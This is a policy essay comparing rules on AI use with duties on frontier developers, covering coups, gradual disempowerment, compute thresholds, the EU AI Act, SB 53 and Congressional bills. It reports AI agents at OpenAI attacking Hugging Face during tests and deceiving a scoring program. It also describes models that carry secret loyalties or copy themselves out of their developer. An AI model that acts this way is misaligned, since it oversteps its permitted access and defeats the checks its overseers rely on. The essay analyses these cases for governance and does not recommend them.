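- **Secret loyalty.** Someone at a developer trains a model to serve them covertly. If that model helps to build its successors, it may pass the loyalty on.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people at a company or in a government control AI that is much better at planning, hacking or designing weapons than anything their opponents have.

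Use-based rules suit some of these dangers better than others. A secret loyalty is a fault in the model that customers can hardly detect, so somebody has to look for it during development. Exclusive access can arise inside a company before it sells anything. An openly loyal model, however, may have no fault. A tester could confirm that it is accurate, secure and obedient, which are the qualities a dictator would want. A rule on government use is probably the better instrument for open loyalty, because testing a model does not settle who may command it.

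The argument is largely untested, since nobody has carried out such a coup. No army has enough capable robots to replace its infantry. But a government could automate surveillance, the drafting of orders and much of its administration without robots, and the people who now do that work can refuse or warn the public.

### Why the law is weak against those who control the state

A use rule relies on officials to detect and punish breaches. If the offender is the head of government, many of those officials work for the offender. An American president can direct federal prosecutors, classify the evidence and pardon people for federal crimes. A leader whose party controls the legislature may be able to change the law before breaking it. After a successful coup, the new rulers decide which laws apply.

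Law can still help because many people can learn from it at once that they should refuse. When President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on 3 December 2024, members of parliament got past troops and police and voted to end it in less than three hours. The Constitutional Court, which removed Yoon from office the following April, attributed the quick vote both to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who acted half-heartedly. AI agents that always obeyed the president would have carried out his orders without that reluctance.

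A rule against coups is therefore most useful well before anyone attempts one, while the people who might refuse to take part still have their jobs. It can limit how far a government may replace them with AI systems and require those systems to obey the law.

### Requiring the legislature's consent

LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes a rule of this kind for the United States. It starts from an existing practice, the Senate's power to confirm the heads of departments. If one AI system did most of a department's work, its design would matter at least as much as the choice of the person in charge. The proposed procedure is:

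1. Congress lists "Protected Use Cases", which might include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and the deployment of troops inside the country.
2. The law prohibits AI in these areas unless Congress has approved the specific system.
3. The president submits a proposal that describes the system, its safeguards, its test results, and who may use it and for what.
4. Congress negotiates changes and passes an ordinary law that permits the deployment.

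Congress would approve narrow systems in advance, along with testing and development. Federal employees who knowingly broke the rule, and suppliers who knowingly helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties.

LawAI gives the example of a system that combines mortgage applications, purchased data, camera footage and intelligence, then identifies possible crimes and recommends prosecutions. The government could have collected every record lawfully, and the system might catch thousands of real criminals. A malicious government could also use it against political opponents and ignore crimes by its friends. Defendants would struggle to prove they had been singled out, because each might be guilty.

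The proposal would change the dispute over "any lawful use", at least for domestic surveillance. A use that Congress had not approved would be unlawful, so a supplier could refuse to help with it without claiming a right to set policy. The list would probably not cover most fighting abroad.

LawAI admits that Congress is gridlocked and short of technical knowledge, and wants it to have its own office of AI experts. A president with a loyal majority could still get Congress to approve almost anything. Enforcing the penalties would also depend partly on prosecutors who answer to the president, although employees and suppliers might fear prosecution under a later administration. Because the government could develop and test a system without approval, a president who decided to ignore the law could already have one ready to use.

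Smaller rules of this type already exist. Curl and Rozenshtein mention that Massachusetts restricts police use of facial recognition and that some cities have banned government agencies from using it at all. A state legislature or city council can discipline its own police, so these rules are more likely to be obeyed than rules for a national government, which has no comparable authority above it.

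### Foreign states and foreign models

A country's law applies mainly within its territory, but it can reach foreign companies that want customers there. The AI Act covers foreign providers that sell AI systems in the EU and some whose systems run elsewhere but produce results for use in the EU. Foreign providers of general-purpose models must usually appoint a representative in the EU. A large company will probably comply to keep its European sales, but a company with no sales or staff there would lose little by ignoring the law.

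In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' personal data. The Chinese company had replied to the authority's questions by claiming that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The app disappeared from Italian app stores, but anyone in Italy could still download the weights of DeepSeek's open models.

The table compares what one country can do with rules on use and with rules on developers.

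| Situation | Domestic rule on use | Domestic rule on developers |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign company sells a hosted model to domestic customers | Binds the customers | Binds the company if it values the market |
| A foreign developer publishes open weights | Binds domestic users whom the police can find | Has little effect unless the developer has business in the country |
| A foreigner attacks with a domestic hosted model | Can require the provider to watch for misuse | Can require safeguards before release |
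| A foreign state uses its own model | Has no effect on that state, but can strengthen domestic targets | Has no effect |

Most of the strongest closed models come from a handful of American companies, so American rules on developers could affect what people in nearly every country can use, while American rules on use mostly affect what happens in the United States. A country with no leading developer, such as Kenya, can regulate uses, restrict sales and protect its own hospitals and power stations, but it cannot inspect a training run in California.

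Both kinds of rule fail against a foreign government's own deployments for the same reason. Governments can agree on limits by treaty, but checking whether a rival's army uses AI in a forbidden way would be very difficult, because the same software can plan both supply deliveries and air strikes.

### How lawful uses could add up to a loss of control

Competition with foreign rivals is one of several pressures behind the cumulative threat. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argued that humanity could permanently lose influence over its future even if no AI system ever tried to take power. The argument runs as follows:

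1. Economies, cultures and states currently give people roughly what they want, though far from perfectly.
2. They do so partly because people vote, buy things and protest, and partly because these systems need human work and thought to function at all.
3. If AI takes over that work, people lose much of their influence, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. The systems already reward some harmful behaviour, such as selling addictive products, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
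5. Trouble spreads between the systems, because a company can use its wealth to influence politics and then use political influence to become wealthier.
6. If all of them drift far enough, people can no longer command resources or change the outcome, and may eventually be unable to meet their basic needs.

About 60 per cent of American national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Companies therefore need people both as workers and as customers. Governments need them as taxpayers and soldiers, which gives even a selfish ruler some reason to keep them healthy and educated. Kulveit and colleagues compare a possible future without this dependence to states that live on oil revenue, which can often ignore their citizens.

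In a hypothetical country, the following happens over twenty years. A supermarket chain lets AI choose its suppliers and set its prices, and food becomes cheaper, so its rivals start using AI the same way. The tax office uses AI to catch cheats. Local newspapers that could no longer afford reporters use AI to cover council meetings. A ministry uses AI to draft regulations and summarise public comments, most of which other AI systems have written for companies. As wages shrink, the government raises most of its revenue from AI companies and pays every citizen an allowance.

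Each of these changes is lawful and makes somebody better off. By the end of the twenty years, though, strikes have little effect because few people work. Citizens depend on the government, which depends on the companies' taxes. People can still vote to reverse the changes, but the officials who knew how to write regulations without AI have retired, and voters learn about the proposal largely from AI.

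A regulator who separately examined how a supermarket, a tax office or a newspaper used AI would find nothing to forbid. If organisations handed AI 5 per cent of their remaining human decisions each year, no single year would stand out as the time to intervene, but people would make only about 36 per cent of the decisions they make now after twenty years, and 8 per cent after fifty.

### Objections to the argument

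AI might create jobs as well as destroy them, as earlier machines did. Kulveit and colleagues reply that those machines automated narrow tasks, whereas AI may compete with people at nearly all mental work, including the new jobs. In one of their illustrations, wages rise for a while and then collapse shortly before full automation. If that is how it would happen, good employment figures before the collapse would not disprove the argument, which makes it harder to test.

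Another reply is that society can correct itself, for example by taxing AI companies and sharing the money. Kulveit and colleagues answer that people would then depend for their income on politicians who no longer needed their taxes. Oil states only partly support this fear, since Norway has large oil revenues and is a stable democracy. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, so strong institutions may need to be in place first.

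*Gradual Disempowerment* also leaves some causal steps uncertain. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. But mass unemployment could bring down governments or cut the spending that pays for AI, and either might stop this loss of power long before it became permanent. Angry voters might also act sooner than the argument implies.

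AI could also help people keep their influence. A model that faithfully served its user could read a thousand-page bill and warn them about a clause that would harm them. Kulveit and colleagues include such AI delegates among their proposals, but they argue that making each system faithful to its user would not be enough. The supermarket's AI can faithfully cut costs while the combined effect of many such systems is something nobody chose.

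These objections make the outcome less certain, and nobody has a good estimate of its probability. But they do little to help a regulator who can look at only one deployment at a time.

### Regulating the total

Use-based rules can also address harm that builds up across many deployments. Air pollution law already does this for cars. One car does little damage, but ten million can make a city's air dangerous, so governments measure the air and tighten the standard for every car. A government could likewise track what share of large companies' decisions AI makes, or how much of its own legislation AI drafts, and require more human involvement as that share rises. Kulveit and colleagues suggest similar measurements, along with mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, limits on AI ownership of assets, and taxes on AI revenue.

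Rules on developers would help less here, because organisations may hand over their decisions faster when a model is reliable. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise concludes that society would have to do much of the work of managing gradual loss of control downstream, through how it adopts AI and whether it meets people's economic needs.

Kulveit and colleagues nevertheless expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more money a limit costs companies, the more they gain by evading it. If only some countries adopt a limit, those that don't may become richer and more powerful, while their citizens have even less influence. Evasion could also be hard to detect. For example, a bank required to have people make half its loan decisions could employ clerks who approve whatever the software recommends.

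## What duties on developers add and what they cost

Developers have some control over most of the dangers that rules on use miss, because they train the model, store its weights, run it before anyone else does and decide when to release it. The European Union and three American states have put duties on developers at these stages, and Congress is considering more. Laufer and colleagues' model predicts that when the law regulates only deployers, developers may leave safety to the businesses they supply. Duties on developers could also prevent this.

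### Which gaps each duty could close

A duty to test models before release would give defenders a head start, which they now get only if the developer chooses to give them one. Testing could also reveal faults that customers can't see, such as a secret loyalty. The EU sets out this duty in its Code of Practice, which explains how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the AI Act. According to a comparison of frontier AI laws by METR (2026), the Code recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days with a model before release, and access to a version with few safeguards if one exists. Under the Code, a developer should bring in independent evaluators for each new frontier model, unless it is similar to an earlier one and at least as safe, and every six months for its most capable models.

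Testing can also be dangerous. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face while the company was measuring their hacking ability, and a duty to test would require similar measurements. A law that requires such tests should therefore also require developers to contain the tests.

Duties to secure weights address theft. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they protect their weights, and the state can fine them for not following what they published. The Code sets a minimum standard of protection against insiders and against outsiders who don't work for a government. It treats a model that copies itself out of the company as an insider. Neither text requires a developer to withstand a foreign intelligence service, which has the least reason of any thief to fear prosecution.

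SB 53 also covers internal use, requiring large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from it, normally every three months. But only sixty days passed between the first note from an OpenAI agent in May 2026 and the attack in July, so a quarterly summary could easily have arrived too late. Even a timely summary would have helped only if OpenAI's staff had understood what the agents were doing.

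Incident reports are useful mostly for preventing the next accident. OpenAI's disclosure of the July attack, for example, led Anthropic to discover breaches in its own tests. A legal duty to report would spread such warnings even when a company prefers to stay quiet.

An outside auditor can check whether a developer keeps its promises, but how much the audit reveals depends on what the auditor has to examine. From 2028 Illinois will require a yearly audit of whether large developers have written, published and followed their safety plans. METR points out that the auditor doesn't have to judge whether the models are safe. A bill in the Massachusetts Senate would go further by requiring independent evaluations of the models themselves every four months, according to Ya Libnan's *Newsom’s big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026).

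All these duties produce information that somebody must be able to act on. The EU's AI Office can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, while the three state laws rely mainly on fines. A power to block releases wouldn't have prevented the July attack, because OpenAI never intended to release the main model involved. To cover such cases, the power has to extend to training and internal use.

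### Computing power as a trigger

Legislators who want to regulate developers have to decide which ones. Most have used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. For a standard language model, a common approximation is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens would take about 10²⁶ operations, which is the threshold in California, New York and Illinois. The AI Act's threshold is 10²⁵.

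The threshold was a fairly good proxy for ability while developers improved their models mainly by making them larger and training them on more data. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, made it a weaker proxy because o1 was trained to reason before answering and gives better answers when it reasons for longer. That reasoning happens after training, so a training threshold doesn't count it. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite a claim by Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, that the method was comparable to making a model's algorithms 100,000 times more efficient. Brown was promoting his employer's product, but other leading developers soon copied the approach.

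Reasoning also let small models do work that had needed large ones. A paper by Microsoft researchers put o1-mini at about 100 billion parameters, though the figure may be wrong. Training a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of the American threshold. A developer can also run dozens of small models together on one task, and the combination may be more dangerous than any of them alone.

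Ball and Ramakrishnan added that training compute is becoming harder to define. Legislators must decide whether to count the computing used to generate artificial training data or to repeat part of a run that failed, and how to treat a more efficient successor that a covered model designs and that falls below the threshold. SB 53 settles one question by counting any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning done after the original training run. If states answer the others differently, the same model could be covered in one state and exempt in the next, and developers would have a reason to stay just below the threshold.

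A fixed compute threshold is likely to cover more and more ordinary models as computing gets cheaper, and a regulator with few technical staff may spend its time on the wrong ones. Carnegie Endowment (2025) also warned that compute thresholds can miss smaller models that gain worrying abilities through more efficient training.

A law could instead apply once a model shows a dangerous ability. But that would give developers a reason not to look for such abilities, and the public currently depends on developers for much of what it knows about these risks.

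### Spending as a trigger

Ball and Ramakrishnan's alternative, a threshold of $1 billion a year in spending on AI research and development, avoids the need for most of these definitions. Legislators can understand a company's accounts more easily than its training methods, and the list of leading companies changes more slowly than the list of leading models. Ball and Ramakrishnan counted five to ten American companies developing frontier AI in 2025. These companies could report regularly on everything they are training, storing or deploying, so nobody would have to decide when an altered model becomes a new one.

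A developer might try to avoid the threshold by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan replied that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat closely linked companies as one, and that evasion would be easy to spot among so few developers.

Two leading advocates of regulating developers admitted that they had no very good answer to the possibility that dangerous abilities will spread to companies that spend far less than frontier developers. Strict rules on using and possessing capable models might then be necessary, but they would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. The two advocates were more confident about investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. They therefore rely on much the same barriers as supporters of use-based regulation for models behind the frontier.

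Recent laws and proposals often combine triggers. The three state laws apply most of their duties to companies that have trained a model above the compute threshold and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a framework that would cover developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. The research budget test would cover well-funded laboratories that have nothing to sell yet.

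The table applies three triggers to imaginary developers.

| Developer | California's SB 53 | AI Act duties for models with systemic risk | $1 billion spending threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large company testing a model it will never release | Applies | Open to dispute | Applies |
| New laboratory with no revenue, which spends $2 billion and trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations | A few duties apply, including incident reports | Apply if it offers the model in the EU | Applies |
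| Small company whose model took 10²⁴ operations and is unusually good at virology | Doesn't apply | Apply only if the EU designates the model | Doesn't apply |

None of the triggers automatically covers the small company, though its model might be the most useful to a bioterrorist. The AI Act comes closest to covering it because European officials can extend the Act's duties to a model below the threshold, but they would first have to learn what the model can do.

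### What binds developers in December 2026

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have applied since August 2025. Developers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The EU's Code of Practice covers four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter. Meta declined to sign, so it must show another way that it complies.

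Under the Act, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Every item on this list requires actual damage or a violation, so a near miss doesn't count. The Code is somewhat broader because signatories must also report serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of model weights, within five days. They have two days to report a serious disruption of infrastructure, ten days for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

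It is unclear whether these duties covered the attack on Hugging Face. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, which could describe the main model in the attack. But the Act's preamble says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties.

SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It defines catastrophic risk by its outcome: more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, through weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes that an AI system commits autonomously, or loss of control. Large developers must publish a plan for managing these risks, called a frontier AI framework, and a report with each new frontier model. The law also protects employees who work on risk if they report a serious danger.

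New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Senate Bill 315 follow the same pattern. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the Illinois law closely mirrors the other two. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* reports maximum fines in New York of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
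|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety plans and audits from January 2028 |
| Compute threshold | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 2 to 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside check | Independent evaluators for most new models | None | None | Yearly audit of procedures |
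| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | Similar to California's |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

California's definition of a reportable incident has much the same weakness as the EU's. It covers deaths and injuries from loss of control or stolen weights, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. A model that deceives its developer to get around its controls can also count, even if nobody is hurt. The July attack injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion of damage, and the independent investigators found that the agents had deceived a scoring program, not the staff. OpenAI might therefore have had no duty under SB 53 to report one of the year's most important warnings.

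The American fines are small for companies of this size. Even for a developer with only $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of that revenue. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, would have tied penalties to the cost of the computing used in training. The maximum was 10 per cent of that cost for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model that took $100 million of computing to train, the maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million.

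A developer's published framework is legally binding, which gives its lawyers a reason to promise little and keep the wording vague. New York requires more detail than California, which may help.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) nevertheless supports starting with mandatory transparency, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, takes a similar view. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices and lets the government check their claims, so that legislators have better evidence when they write the next law. This is sensible if serious warnings come before a catastrophe and companies have to report them, but the law defines an incident so narrowly that they may not have to.

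States are already adding to this regulatory model. In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills on independent organisations that verify AI safety and issued an order to put them into effect sooner. Tam notes in *United States* that Connecticut chose a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers.

### What Congress is considering

The federal government has so far tried harder to limit state AI laws than to write its own. An executive order of December 2025 threatened to withhold federal money from states whose AI laws conflict with national policy. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* says the order helped weaken laws in several states, including Colorado. But the order did not stop California, New York or Illinois from regulating frontier developers.

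In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for legislation. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* lists the goals as protecting children, holding down electricity costs, respecting intellectual property, preventing censorship and teaching Americans to use AI. None of these directly concerns mass casualties or loss of control.

The Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published in June, separates development from use most clearly. States could still regulate how people use AI within their borders, but for three years they could not regulate how companies build it. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that large developers would instead have federal duties much like California's, with audits by licensed auditors every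 six months and fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. The federal duties would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

That division would be hard to apply to a developer's internal use of its own models. If California required OpenAI to monitor agents during hacking tests, OpenAI could argue that the rule regulated development, while the state could argue that it regulated how the company used its agents. A court would have to decide, and its ruling would determine whether any state could regulate the activity that led to the July attack.

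Obernolte's FRONTIER Act, also from June, largely avoids that problem. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says the bill would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use if the activity "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The bill also includes incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says Trahan is now rewriting it. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal law, and would add disclosures and audits for AI systems that help build their successors.

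Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar discussed a duty of care that would require developers to design their most advanced models with the goal of preventing catastrophe. The government could block an unsafe release, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The commerce secretary could also demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test products (Reuters, 2026, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*). The talks had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

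Senator Maria Cantwell's outline of 7 October combines duties on developers with rules on how AI is used. MeriTalk reports that developers of potentially catastrophic models would face federal standards, testing and audits before release. Businesses would also need human oversight when they use AI in employment, health care and credit, and people could challenge the resulting decisions.

| Proposal | How it treats development and use | Status in early December 2026 |
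|---|---|---|
| White House framework | Mostly concerns effects on the public | Request to Congress from March |
| Great American AI Act | Separates them: states keep use and lose development | Discussion draft from June |
| FRONTIER Act | Regulates developers, including their internal use | House bill, being rewritten |
| Senate duty of care | Regulates developers of the most advanced models | Talks stalled in September |
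| Cantwell's outline | Regulates both | Outline from October |
| White House accord | Covers developers | Voluntary, signed in September |

OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord. They agreed to monitor their models' capabilities, hire outside auditors and have a board committee oversee the results, according to CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*. Nobody can penalise a company for breaking the accord.

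None of the bills has become law, and legislators still disagree about whether federal rules should override state rules. Democrats will control both chambers from January, with 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House, but they would still need Republican votes to reach the 60 usually required to end debate in the Senate. President Trump has suggested that he wouldn't sign new rules for AI, and overriding a veto would take more Republican support, since it requires 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House if every member votes. Cruz has said he hopes the parties can agree on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. A bill limited to that risk may therefore have a better chance than a broad one.

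A new federal law might not add much paperwork for companies that already comply with the state laws. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that all three states let developers meet some state duties by following substantially equivalent federal standards.

### Free speech

In the United States, a developer may have a constitutional defence that someone who misuses a model lacks. The First Amendment restricts laws that stop people publishing or force them to speak. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court treated the source code of encryption software as protected speech and rejected a licensing scheme for exporting it, though the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. A developer could argue by analogy that the government can't stop it from publishing a model's weights.

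The government could reply that programmers read source code to learn how it works, while nobody learns much from reading the hundreds of billions of numbers that make up a model's weights. It could also cite *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), in which another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did, not any ideas it expressed. The same reasoning might allow limits on weights that help people make weapons.

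Transparency duties raise a different problem because they compel companies to speak. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), an appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled categories such as hate speech. Safety test results are more factual than those reports, and courts usually give states more freedom to require factual statements about products. Confidential incident reports and security rules should be even easier to defend. Laws on use have an advantage here because they can prohibit acts, such as releasing a pathogen, without restricting speech.

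### Open models made abroad

American duties don't apply to a foreign developer with no business in the United States, so a law that keeps a dangerous ability from the public may work only until foreign open-weight models have the same ability. Strict rules might also drive customers to those models, which they could run without anyone monitoring them.

Requiring developers to protect weights and training secrets from theft could give defenders more time before that happens, because it makes a leading model harder to copy. Testing partly offsets this gain. Twenty business days of testing takes about a month, a third of the three-month lead Epoch AI estimated in 2025, although a developer can do other work on the release while evaluators have the model.

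Cantwell proposes working with allies on common standards and setting up a secure channel with China for AI emergencies, modelled on the Cold War "red phone". The channel might help the two governments contain an accident, but it wouldn't stop a company in either country from publishing a model's weights.

### Small companies and concentrated power

The revenue threshold exempts small developers from most of the state duties. Engine, a group that lobbies for start-ups, objects in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* that rules written for the largest models still affect the small companies that build on them. Lawyers' current advice gives this objection some support. Tam suggests that businesses check their contracts with AI developers for new safety and reporting obligations, so customers may have to do part of the work.

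Industry groups also object to liability. While New York's governor was considering the RAISE Act, CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, complained that the bill would hold developers liable for what other people did with their models. Even so, duties on developers may cost less overall than duties on use, because they apply to a few wealthy companies, whereas Texas's HB 1709 would have applied to thousands of ordinary employers, banks and hospitals.

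Howard's warning that restricting models concentrates power applies much more to some duties than to others. Publishing a safety plan or reporting an incident does not change anyone's access to a model, and may help outsiders learn more about what the most powerful companies are doing. Limiting a model to approved users creates the privileged group he feared, and a permanent ban on publishing capable models would make that group's advantage permanent.

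The companies may also gain influence over the rules. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed both bills that Newsom signed in September, and Anthropic has drafted a federal bill. Dean Ball, who advised on *Trust but Verify*, now works at OpenAI, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote it, has joined Anthropic. None of this makes their proposals wrong, and regulators need people who understand the technology. But a leading company can usually afford to comply with rules that a new competitor can't.

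Authority to halt models would concentrate power in the government. An administration could threaten to block a company's next model unless the company dropped its limits on military use. This is a realistic worry after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which one federal judge found unlawful retaliation. Under Anthropic's draft bill, only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model, and it would have to show a federal judge in Washington a foreseeable risk that the model will soon cause harm on the scale that SB 53 defines as catastrophic. These limits would make political abuse of companies, including Anthropic, harder, but they could also delay a necessary order.

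### What testing can miss

Stoica argues that testers can't foresee every use, but rare dangerous acts are hard to rule out even in the uses they do foresee. Suppose an evaluator gives a model 1,000 tasks and sees no dangerous act. If the model acts dangerously in a proportion p of such tasks, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. That chance is 5 per cent when p is about 0.003, so the evaluator can be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below about 3 in 1,000. A service that handled a million similar tasks a day could still produce up to 3,000 dangerous acts a day. Ruling out a rate of one in a million with the same confidence would take about 3 million tests without a failure.

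The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both. The first assumption is less likely to hold for reasoning models, because a customer who gives the model more thinking time than the evaluator did may get a more capable system.

Developers can also combine models. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagined a company with a powerful agent that has no secret information about biological weapons and a much weaker model that has such information. An evaluator might pass each model separately and miss what the two could do together.

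Even after a clean result, a regulator therefore still needs monitoring after release and working barriers outside the model.

### Evidence that the duties work

Experts strongly support several of these duties. *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 98 per cent agreed at least somewhat that leading laboratories should assess risks before deployment, test for dangerous capabilities and allow outside audits. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 measures. Incident reporting, pre-release risk assessments and pre-release outside audits ranked highest, with more than 60 per cent agreement in each of four risk areas.

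These surveys show which measures experts expect to work, but they can't show that the measures work, because hardly any company had such legal duties at the time and people who choose to work on AI safety may favour safety rules.

There is little public evidence yet on compliance. Ziosi and her co-authors focus on how California should carry out SB 53 and conclude that the state needs better ways to evaluate models and more information about serious incidents. When California sued OpenAI in November, it relied on laws much older than SB 53.

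The most direct evidence available, from the 2026 breaches, is discouraging. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all published safety frameworks before their models broke into other organisations' systems. A framework protects only the activities it covers. OpenAI monitored its models' reasoning during much of their training, but not in the tests that led to the July attack. If its framework didn't require monitoring in those tests, OpenAI could have passed an Illinois-style audit of whether it followed its own procedures.

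But the breaches don't show that legal duties are useless, because nobody knows how many more there would have been without the frameworks. Most of the laws were also still untested in July. The AI Office could not yet enforce the AI Act's duties on developers, and the New York and Illinois laws had not taken effect. Only California's law was fully in force, and it had applied for about six months.
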